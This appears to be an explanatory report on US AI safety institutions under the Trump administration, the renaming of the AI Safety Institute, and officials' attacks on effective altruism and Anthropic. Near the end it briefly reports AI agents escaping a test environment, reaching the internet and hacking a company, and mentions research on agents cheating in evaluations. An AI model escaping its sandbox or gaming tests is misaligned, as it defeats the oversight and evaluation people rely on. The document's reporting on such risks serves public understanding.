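# The Trump administration, AI safety institutions and effective altruism

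## What are AI safety institutions, and how is effective altruism connected with them?

AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Those doing this work include a small government office in Washington, nonprofit testing groups, campaigners, philanthropic funders and the AI companies themselves. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and time can do the most good. Its early causes included malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. Later, a large part of the movement turned to the danger that advanced AI might destroy humanity, and put money and people into AI safety. The Trump administration wants American AI to develop faster and has come to treat the movement as an opponent.

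### From a drowning child to artificial intelligence

The effective altruism movement traces its ideas to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. His *Famine, affluence, and morality* (1972) discusses nine million refugees from East Bengal, whom rich countries could have fed but mostly did not. According to the figures he used, keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost £464 million, and total aid by then was about £65 million.

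Singer argues that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. He thinks a weaker version is enough for his purposes, in which people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a death. Almost everyone agrees about the pond, but they may not notice that the principle they have accepted makes no allowance for distance or for how many other people could help.

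Singer argues that people can owe more than £5 to famine relief even if £5 from everybody would be enough. Not everybody is giving £5, so there will not be enough, and a further pound still prevents suffering. He therefore considers famine relief a duty, whereas most people consider it charity, which is good to give but not wrong to withhold.

Singer considers the worry that people will ignore a moral code too far beyond their capacities, and replies that what they find possible depends a great deal on what those around them do. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, whom the essay inspired, launched Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. According to the organisation's page on the essay, *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, 11,189 people have taken the pledge, and reading Singer's pond example too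 literally leads to guilt and then to inaction.

That left the problem of where the money should go. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had quit their finance jobs in 2007 to work on it. By GiveWell's account, they used $300,000 from former coworkers to set up the organisation, which analyses how effective charities are. Earlier attempts to rate charities had looked at things like overhead and executive pay. GiveWell and others wanted to know how much good a charity was doing, as the philosopher Theodore Lechterman told the news agency AFP for an explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

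The step from malaria to AI takes one more premise. If distance in space makes no moral difference, perhaps distance in time makes none either, and then people not yet born count too. There could be trillions of them. Longtermism is the view, held by part of the EA movement, that protecting future generations is a leading moral priority. To see how it changes the sums, suppose that a trillion people may yet live, and that some project cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million. In expectation that is worth a million lives, and a charity that hands out bed nets would need an enormous budget to match it. (The figures are invented, but this is the shape of the reasoning.)

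Many people reject this calculation. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader from The Economist that the Hindustan Times reprinted, objects that nobody can really weigh such quantities, because populations, discount rates and technologies are uncertain so far into the future. It also objects that extinction is so dire that even a small chance of it swamps the claims of people who are suffering now. These are good objections to longtermism, but they do less to weaken the worry about AI, which need not depend on longtermism. Someone who thinks that AI might kill people alive today has reason enough to try to prevent that.

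The worry also came from rationalism, an online community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far cleverer than people might kill everyone. Rationalists and effective altruists overlap heavily, in members as well as ideas. Effective altruism has also kept its older causes. Richard Chappell, a professor at the University of Miami and a proponent of EA, told AFP that its three main causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, and he called the last "the most controversial one".

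### FTX, and who belongs to the movement

Early on, the movement urged talented people to take high-paying jobs in finance or consulting and give the money away. Sam Bankman-Fried was the most famous person to do so. He said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could donate, and he championed EA in public. For a while, his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, looked like proof that the method worked. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

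According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Bankman-Fried had been the movement's standard-bearer, and his conviction damaged its reputation. His fortune was also gone, along with any money EA causes might have received from it. Whatever Bankman-Fried really believed, critics could now cite his case to support a common complaint against EA, that its calculations of the best overall outcome leave too little room for plain rules such as keeping promises.

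Effective altruism is a loose movement, so any description of its membership is rough. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site. It found that about 70% of members lean left, 68.8% are male and 75% are white, with an average age of 32.4. People choose whether to answer such a survey, so it probably overrepresents keen members. Still, the 70% figure is high enough to support calling the membership left-leaning. Showing that politics influences the work of a particular charity or testing group would require other evidence.

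### Five kinds of institution

Bodies that work on AI safety have very different powers, so a fact about one does not necessarily apply to another.

Government institutes test AI systems. The American one began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the standards agency NIST in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its job is to assess the safety of new AI models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The same report compares AI safety with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards.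 The AI institute started instead with voluntary promises by the leading companies to share details of their models.

Independent evaluators also test models, but they have no government authority. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length and difficulty of tasks an AI system can finish on its own, because a system that can work alone for days could do more harm than one that needs help every few minutes. An evaluator can publish an alarming result but can't stop a company from releasing the model, and it usually needs the company's cooperation to get early access to it.

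Advocacy groups try to influence law and public opinion. One of them, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, published an open letter in March 2023 asking AI developers to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder associated with EA. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011 to give away their fortune. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software firm Asana. Open Philanthropy became a separate entity from GiveWell in June 2017. Its *About Us* page from before the name change listed Tuna and Moskovitz as its main funders.

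The list also includes the AI companies, which build the systems that everyone else on it is worried about. Anthropic makes the Claude models, does safety research on them and sells them, so it stands to gain or lose financially from how the government responds to what it says about the dangers of AI.

Forlini reports that many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believe AI could do humanity both great good and great harm. The Economist says they also helped start OpenAI and Anthropic, on the theory that people who understood the dangers should control the technology. It adds that they have probably sped up AI development by creating more labs and so more competition. If so, the movement's record doesn't fit well with the view that it only wants to slow AI down.

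### Four ways to be "EA-linked"

People use "linked to effective altruism" for ties of quite different strength. Four senses are worth keeping apart:

1. Money: a funder or donor from the movement has given to the body, or invested in it.
2. Staff: people from the movement founded it, run it or work there.
3. Declared allegiance: the body or its leaders say that they belong to the movement.
4. Shared ideas: its leaders hold views that are common in the movement, for example that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

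An institution can have any of these links to EA without the others. OpenAI, for example, has a financial link. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave it $30 million in 2017, when it was a young nonprofit that Elon Musk had helped to create two years earlier to guard against the threat he saw in AI. The grant permanently makes OpenAI EA-linked in the financial sense, but a nine-year-old grant is a weak basis for predicting its conduct in 2026. How much a grant matters depends on its size, its timing and, above all, whether the recipient still needs the money.

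Staff ties are more informative, because people bring their convictions to work. But it still matters whether the effective altruists in an organisation make its decisions or only work there.

A declaration of allegiance would be the plainest evidence, and it is also the easiest to withhold. After FTX, and all the more since officials began attacking the movement by name, a chief executive has every reason to stay clear of the label. (Before FTX the incentives may well have run the other way, since the movement had money and prestige to share.)

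Shared ideas are the weakest kind of connection to effective altruism. Musk warned for years that AI threatened humanity. A definition that included everyone who has given such warnings would include many people who have never thought about effective altruism.

### Anthropic as a worked example

Anthropic is the company officials most often have in mind when they talk about EA. Whether it is connected with EA depends on which of the four senses is meant.

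Bankman-Fried was an early investor, and Time magazine found deep EA ties among the company's early funders, as Scribner reports. But an investor, unlike a donor, gets a share of the company and may simply expect a profit. Bankman-Fried's profit and charitable motives are hard to separate, since he claimed to be making money in order to give it away.

Time also found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, was once the roommate of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's co-founder and president. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, until 2023, according to GiveWell's *Former Members of the Board of Directors*, and he went to work at Anthropic in 2025. The marriage doesn't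 establish Daniela Amodei's own philosophy, but Karnofsky's ties give the movement's senior people unusually easy access to the company's. They also create a conflict of interest that both sides ought to disclose wherever the funder's grants relate to the company's business.

Dario Amodei says he is not part of the effective altruism movement, AFP reports, though it calls his personal and professional circle "entwined" with it. According to Scribner, neither he nor his sister has identified as an effective altruist. Both have a stake in the question and the label is damaging, so the denial is weak evidence of what they privately think. The funding and staff ties exist whatever the Amodeis call themselves.

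Anthropic and effective altruism share many ideas. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay arguing that the growing risks of AI warranted a slowdown, which leading effective altruists also want. Yet Anthropic still builds some of the most capable models in the world, which is hard to reconcile with the views of the most worried people in the movement.

Anthropic is linked to effective altruism through money, staff and ideas, but has not declared allegiance to the movement. Shared friends and early funding are not enough to show that the movement *directs* the company. A critic making that claim would need further evidence, such as a decision that makes sense for effective altruism but makes no sense for Anthropic's business.

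### The officials

Six people who serve or have served in the administration recur in this story. Two of them have left their White House posts.

- David Sacks was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026, when he said that his 130 days as a special government employee were up, according to The Block's *Patrick Witt exits White House crypto role as Clarity Act stalls* (2026).
- Sriram Krishnan was the White House AI adviser who shaped Trump's AI action plan, as Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, describes him; he left in June 2026 and is raising a venture fund, according to The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*.
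- Jay Clayton is Director of National Intelligence, and in October 2026 Trump also chose him to head the new Super Intelligence Force, a federal coordinating group on AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).
- Emil Michael is the under secretary of defense for research and engineering and a vice chair of the Force, in which Sacks is an external participant, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.
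- Pete Hegseth is Defense Secretary, and still held the post on 2 December 2026, when Vincent (2026) published *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.
- Howard Lutnick is Commerce Secretary, which makes him responsible for the department that houses the government's AI institute; the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) has announced that he will testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

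## What happened to the government's own AI Safety Institute?

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department in November 2023, under the president's executive order on AI. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the institute aimed to assess AI's risks, publish safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and bring interested organisations together in a consortium. Howard Lutnick became Commerce Secretary in February 2025.

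Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, said in March 2024 that it would focus on reducing the risks of AI models. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, she emphasized watermarking, which means marking AI-made content so that people can identify it. The institute also talked with allied governments about fair conditions for companies that operate across borders. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with it on safety tests of their major models.

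Those agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no power to demand a model or to keep a dangerous one off the market.

### From the repeal to the Paris speech

Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office. The institute survived, but it no longer had the backing of either the order or an act of Congress, so its future depended on the new administration's plans for it.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" as a threat to a transformative industry. *Which AI camp has Trump's ear now?*, an opinion article in The Business Times, places the speech in a wider pattern. It argues that for most of its first year, the administration saw talk of safety as either a polite word for censorship or an attempt by one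 company to hold back its competitors.

The second suspicion rests on a serious argument against regulation, but the institute didn't regulate anyone, and developers could decline its tests. The argument is that large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff and start-ups often can't, so a safety rule may protect the companies it was supposed to restrain. Rules could also slow American developers while Chinese ones carry on.

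Kelly left the institute in February, the same month as the speech. Press reports that month also said that NIST might dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees, who are typically in their first year or two in a job. That estimate covered the whole agency, but the institute was so new that it was bound to have many probationary employees.

### The statement of 3 June 2025

Lutnick announced the institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 3 June. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

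He gave no example of either censorship or regulation. The complaint is a weak description of what the institute had done, since its standards were not binding. It makes more sense as a worry about where the institute was heading. Voluntary government guidance can become harder to ignore over time, because customers, insurers and courts may start to treat following it as the mark of a responsible company. The institute perhaps came closest to matters of speech with watermarking, which concerns what people publish.

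The statement lists six duties. Most are justified on national security grounds, which Lutnick had just accused others of abusing. The table compares these duties with the institute's earlier aims, as described by Nextgov and Investing News Network.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Voluntary agreements, including with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
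| Testing | Safety evaluations of major models | Unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Kept, with a security focus |
| Standards | Transparency, robustness and reliability of models | Guidelines on security, and help with voluntary industry standards | Kept, but narrower |
| Foreign AI systems | Not a headline aim | Assessing adversaries' systems, their spread, and any backdoors or foreign influence in them | Added |
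| Foreign governments | Cooperation with allies | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and securing US dominance of international standards | Added |
| AI-made content | Watermarking | No mention | Gone |

The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the old name, and in none of the six duties. "Security" replaces it. Security is mostly about people who want to do harm, such as a hacker who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. Safety includes that as well as harm the system causes without anyone intending it.

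The word "demonstrable" matters too. An evaluator can demonstrate today that a model helps a novice with dangerous chemistry, but demonstrating in advance that people might lose control of a later system is far harder. The statement doesn't name loss of control as a risk, but the phrase "such as" leaves room to add it, and CAISI's later work on AI agents has partly done so.

### A new name or a new purpose?

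Observers immediately disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop, in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, judged the body's primary role to be "more or less the same", since it would still test models, write guidance and act as industry's contact in government. Brad Carson, president of the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in the group's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie). Their view is supported by *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025), a slide presentation in which the agency's acting director confirmed, a week after the renaming, that CAISI would stay within NIST and keep working with its laboratories.

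Carvao (2025), in an opinion article listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, took the opposite view. He saw a shift from a vision of AI governance that stresses long-term risk and public accountability to one that puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

Both sides are right about a good deal, because FedScoop and Carson looked at the institute's tasks while Carvao looked at their purpose. Carson also had a reason to stress continuity. His group wanted Congress to give the institute more resources and authority, and it is easier to ask a Republican Congress to fund a bipartisan project than a Biden project.

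CAISI's change of purpose matters most when its duties conflict. Suppose it finds a serious flaw in an American model. As a tester, it has reason to document the flaw thoroughly. But it also has a duty to guard against unnecessary foreign restrictions, and a published report might be the best evidence a foreign regulator could have for restricting the model. The old institute already had a conflict of interest, since it needed the goodwill of the companies whose products it tested. Lutnick's statement wrote another into the mandate.

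The institute's second renaming followed a late September 2026 order in which Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order, which calls the new term a better fit for the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far cleverer than people. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* points out that the order uses the term for everything that already counted as AI in federal law.

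CAISI became CAISSI. In late November 2026, the centre's official NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed the six duties of June 2025 nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". This was only a change of name, whereas the 2025 renaming also added new duties and left out old ones.

### The reporting rule

Biden's officials had planned one compulsory measure to go with the institute's voluntary work. On 9 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), another part of the Commerce Department, proposed reporting requirements for the development of advanced AI models and for computing clusters, the linked machines that developers use to train such models. Officials said the rule would help prevent "dangerous accidents".

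The proposal was made under Biden's executive order, so Trump's repeal of the order removed its basis. It nevertheless stayed on the federal regulatory agenda until the government formally withdrew it in December 2025, according to The New Republic's *Trump Quietly Killed AI Safeguard After Accepting Millions*, which summarises an investigation by the news site The Lever. The Bureau's notice confirms that the proposal was made, but the evidence for its withdrawal is The Lever's reporting.

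The New Republic connects the decision with AI executives' donations to Trump's political groups, but the rule had poor prospects once the order was revoked, regardless of donations. It also calls the rule a major guardrail, which slightly overstates a reporting requirement. As the Bureau described it, the proposal would have required companies to tell the government what they were building, but would not have given officials the power to block a release.

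Still, the withdrawal cut CAISI off from a source of information it can't easily replace. Companies that sign agreements show CAISI their models, but a company that doesn't want to be tested can decline to sign, and its models may be the ones that most need testing.

### What CAISI tests

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which gave CAISI more tasks. CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks, and to examine whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The plan also called for the country to prepare for AI failures. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides, quotes the plan's recommendation that NIST, including CAISI, work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards and response frameworks take AI into account.

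CAISI's best-known publications are about Chinese systems. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST's news list, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their makers can't recall them after release, so a public assessment is useful to people deciding whether to install them.

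Much of CAISI's work on American models happens before release, under agreements with the developers. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These built on earlier partnerships that had been renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

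Developers often give evaluators a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The released version will usually refuse to help with, say, a nerve agent, so testing it mostly measures how well the refusals work. With the safeguards off, evaluators can see what the model could do for someone who got around them. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

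The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which goes beyond the June 2025 statement that CAISI would lead *unclassified* evaluations. The official description of its duties still used that word in November 2026. Answering some of the most important questions about weapons requires classified knowledge, so the change probably improves the tests, but outsiders will hear less about the results.

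CAISI has also agreed with the General Services Administration to support the evaluation of AI when the federal government buys it, and signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. It has continued to work with Britain's AI Security Institute, despite its new duty to resist foreign regulation.

In October 2026 the company Scale AI, one of CAISI's partners, published DualChem, a test that the two had developed together. It contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests, which models have learned to detect. DualChem uses realistic questions that either a student or a poisoner might ask, and is meant to measure how much the answers help a novice.

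Scale tested about 30 leading models on the benchmark. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, they were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. More worryingly, the models still answered in most scenarios even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but the data didn't show this. These are Scale's own figures, and the company has an interest in showing that governments need tests like the ones it makes. But the work is very close to what an AI safety office would have done, and the partnership behind it dates from February 2025, four months before the institute was renamed.

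### The silence about results

In August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, makes the broader claim that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

By mid-November CAISSI had published a guide to key practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of "super intelligence", which NIST included in its news list. The guide matters for the argument about "demonstrable" risks because an incident during training or testing may not involve a malicious user. CAISSI's page also carries a research post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a problem with the behaviour of the system itself.

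In late November, the news section of CAISI's page still featured the assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from June. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, CAISI had also revealed little about how it evaluates language models. Outsiders therefore have trouble judging even the results it did publish.

There are decent reasons to keep some findings private. A report that explains how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous, and no company would hand over an unreleased product if its competitors could soon read about it. A short public summary could avoid most of these problems by giving the type of risk, the method and the overall result, but not the dangerous details. Without a summary, the public has to trust both the company and the government, and can't tell whether an evaluation changed anything.

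### The consortium

The AI Safety Institute Consortium kept its name longer than the institute did. NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026 and invited new members. The original consortium brought together more than 280 organisations to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. According to NIST's announcement, the new one will focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treated the change as part of the wider shift under Trump.

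Its programme has changed less than the new name suggests. Of the six task groups, one drafts standards for testing AI systems, and others work on evaluation methods, documentation templates and tools for assessing risks and impacts. Another is the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security, which NIST is restarting. The remaining group, which has "bias" in its title, will study misinformation and other failings of language models with IARPA, a research agency that serves the intelligence services. Bias and misinformation are odd subjects to keep if the aim was to purge everything that conservatives associate with censorship, but the group may have been easier to keep because its purpose is to let intelligence analysts use the models with confidence.

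NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, say that much of the previous work will continue and that activities are expected to "resume in earnest" in August. Like "restarting", this wording implies that the work had stopped, or at least slowed considerably. Comparing only the old and new lists of tasks would not reveal that lost time.

The same document limits what members may say in public. Their amended agreements contain an approved description of the consortium, and NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against members who go beyond it. Members may repost NIST's announcements, and they should send opinion articles to the agency for clearance. This is partly ordinary caution, because a company might otherwise present its membership as a government endorsement of its products. The limits are a greater burden for a university or campaign group, because they restrict public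 discussion by the people who know most about the consortium's work.

### Four directors and $10 million

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns became director in April and was gone within days. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over about a week after that report and resigned in July.

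The Commerce Department gave no public reason for Fall's resignation. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a department official indicated that everyone had understood the appointment as interim from the start. But NIST's announcement of the May agreements had called him simply "CAISI Director". NIST director Arvind Raman then also became acting head of CAISI. He was considering candidates for the permanent post by July, but it was still empty in early November.

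Counting Kelly, the institute has had three directors and an acting director in under three years. The turnover matters more because CAISI depends on voluntary agreements rather than settled rules. A company about to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off will want to know who will be in charge next month.

The centre's funding has been more stable, though low. It gets $10 million a year, the same sum that EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online wiki that calls for some caution, gives for its first budget in March 2024. If that is right, the administration has not cut the institute's funding, which counts against the idea that the administration wanted to strangle it. But as models become far more capable, the same budget buys less assurance. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Since the centre tests OpenAI's own models, the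 request is at least some evidence that the tests are not a great burden on innovation.

### Did the security worries of 2026 make it stronger?

The case for a larger role is fairly good. The White House has emphasised CAISI's part in evaluating advanced models, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, at a time when those models could change what hackers can do. The May agreements brought in more companies and made classified work possible. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Committee approval is only an early step, but if the bill became law, a later president or Commerce Secretary would find it harder to remake the centre with a press release.

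However, the administration has left CAISI out of some important decisions. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, and didn't name CAISI among the participants. NDTV took the omission as a sign that the centre had been sidelined. The evidence is suggestive at most, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which was named. Still, one of the centre's main jobs is to find out what AI can do to computer systems, so one would expect it to be named too.

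The clearest change is in who directs the work. Around April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly with his department: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to those two men. This account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to The Information, as summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former government officials told the Associated Press, also anonymously, that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

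A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people who make decisions about AI. This is reasonable, since a warning about a dangerous model is of little use if it takes weeks to reach anyone who can act on it. Some observers also think that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

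Critics fear that officials could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. CAISSI's reports on particular models have stopped appearing, which makes that fear harder to dispel, because published results let outsiders notice if the conclusions start to follow the politics. Its senior staff are also moving closer to an administration that wants American AI to win. Raman remains acting head of the centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, but its leading officials may soon answer to somebody else.

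## What do administration officials say is wrong with effective altruism?

In early 2025 JD Vance and Howard Lutnick criticized AI safety in general terms. That October David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of frightening people for commercial gain. Over the next eleven months officials and their allies widened the attack from Anthropic to a lobby, and then to effective altruism as a philosophy. They also added new accusations, some of which are hard to reconcile with Sacks's original one.

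### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

The quarrel began with *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk that Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published in his newsletter on 13 October 2025. Clark finds AI systems frightening because something very complex is happening inside them that people can't fully explain or predict. He explains in a preamble that his argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

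Marginal Revolution's *We Turned the Light On—and the AI Looked Back* (2025) quotes his opening, a childhood memory. As a boy he was afraid of the shapes in his dark bedroom, until he turned on the light and saw a pile of clothes or a lampshade. He says that in 2025 humanity has turned on the light and found "true creatures".

Clark also described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" on X, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), and Sacks replied there on 14 October. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

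Regulatory capture occurs when a company or group shapes regulation to serve its own interest. So Sacks was answering a claim about AI with a claim about Anthropic's motives. Both could be true, since a company can profit from a justified fear, as smoke alarm makers do.

The law behind the dispute was probably California's SB 53, which requires AI developers to disclose more about their work and protects whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. OpenAI did not say that it could "live with it" until after the bill had passed.

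Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and would have preferred a single federal standard, but had backed California's law because Washington hadn't produced one. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. He also argued that sensible rules now would help AI avoid the kind of reactive, restrictive regulation that was imposed on nuclear power.

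Others in the industry soon took sides. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had put money into Anthropic, praised the company as "one of the good guys". Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, endorsed Sacks.

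A week after Sacks's post, Dario Amodei responded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He strongly agreed with Vance that people should get as much as possible from AI's helpful uses, such as medical research, and minimize the harmful ones. He also pointed out that Anthropic had publicly praised some of Trump's executive orders on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). The statement was conciliatory, but Amodei did not withdraw Anthropic's support for regulation.

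Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. He noted that the White House had recently approved the company's Claude app for government use, and said that Anthropic had chosen to present itself as "a foe of the Trump administration".

### From a company to a movement

Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts that same week and criticized effective altruism by name. According to Nolan, Krishnan argued that the "EA" and AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and was angry about losing influence and credibility. He referred to an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". He also warned that overregulation could let China dominate the field.

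By November Sacks had a similar phrase, the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Both play on "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's name for the alliance between the armed forces and arms makers. The comparison implies that people who warn about AI have come to depend on alarm for their income, as arms makers depend on the threat of war.

Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion effort by a network of effective altruist billionaires, with Sam Bankman-Fried among its backers. The obvious explanation is instead that Americans worry about their jobs and privacy. Bankman-Fried had lost his wealth three years earlier, so he might have helped build such a network but could no longer have been paying for it.

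In August 2026 Sacks renewed his criticism of Anthropic, accusing it of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Fortune (2026) reported that he again called Amodei's strategy regulatory capture. Another critic in the same article blamed Amodei for the public's negative view of AI, which had contributed to opposition to new data centres. Anthropic disputed its critics' account of what Amodei had said.

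### September 2026, day by day

In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer begins his account of the administration's hostility in July, when OpenAI revealed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic around 9 September. He said that researchers there believed AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September, according to the news agency ANI. He described enormous benefits as well as dangers, and asked for slower development to give people time to learn how to control the technology. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk also called for a slowdown, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*.

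Trump responded on Monday 14 September, writing on Truth Social, his social network, that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* reports that he had called the warnings a "HOAX" in an earlier post. He likened them to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments, according to Scribner.

A few hours later Trump called in to a live event held by the podcast *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts. Sacks was on stage with Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips most AI developers use. Huang put the call on speaker, and Trump said that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax."

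Officials were already suggesting that effective altruists were behind the alleged hoax. By Tuesday the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Singer writes that he first took it for satire. He asks how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could now object to effectiveness.

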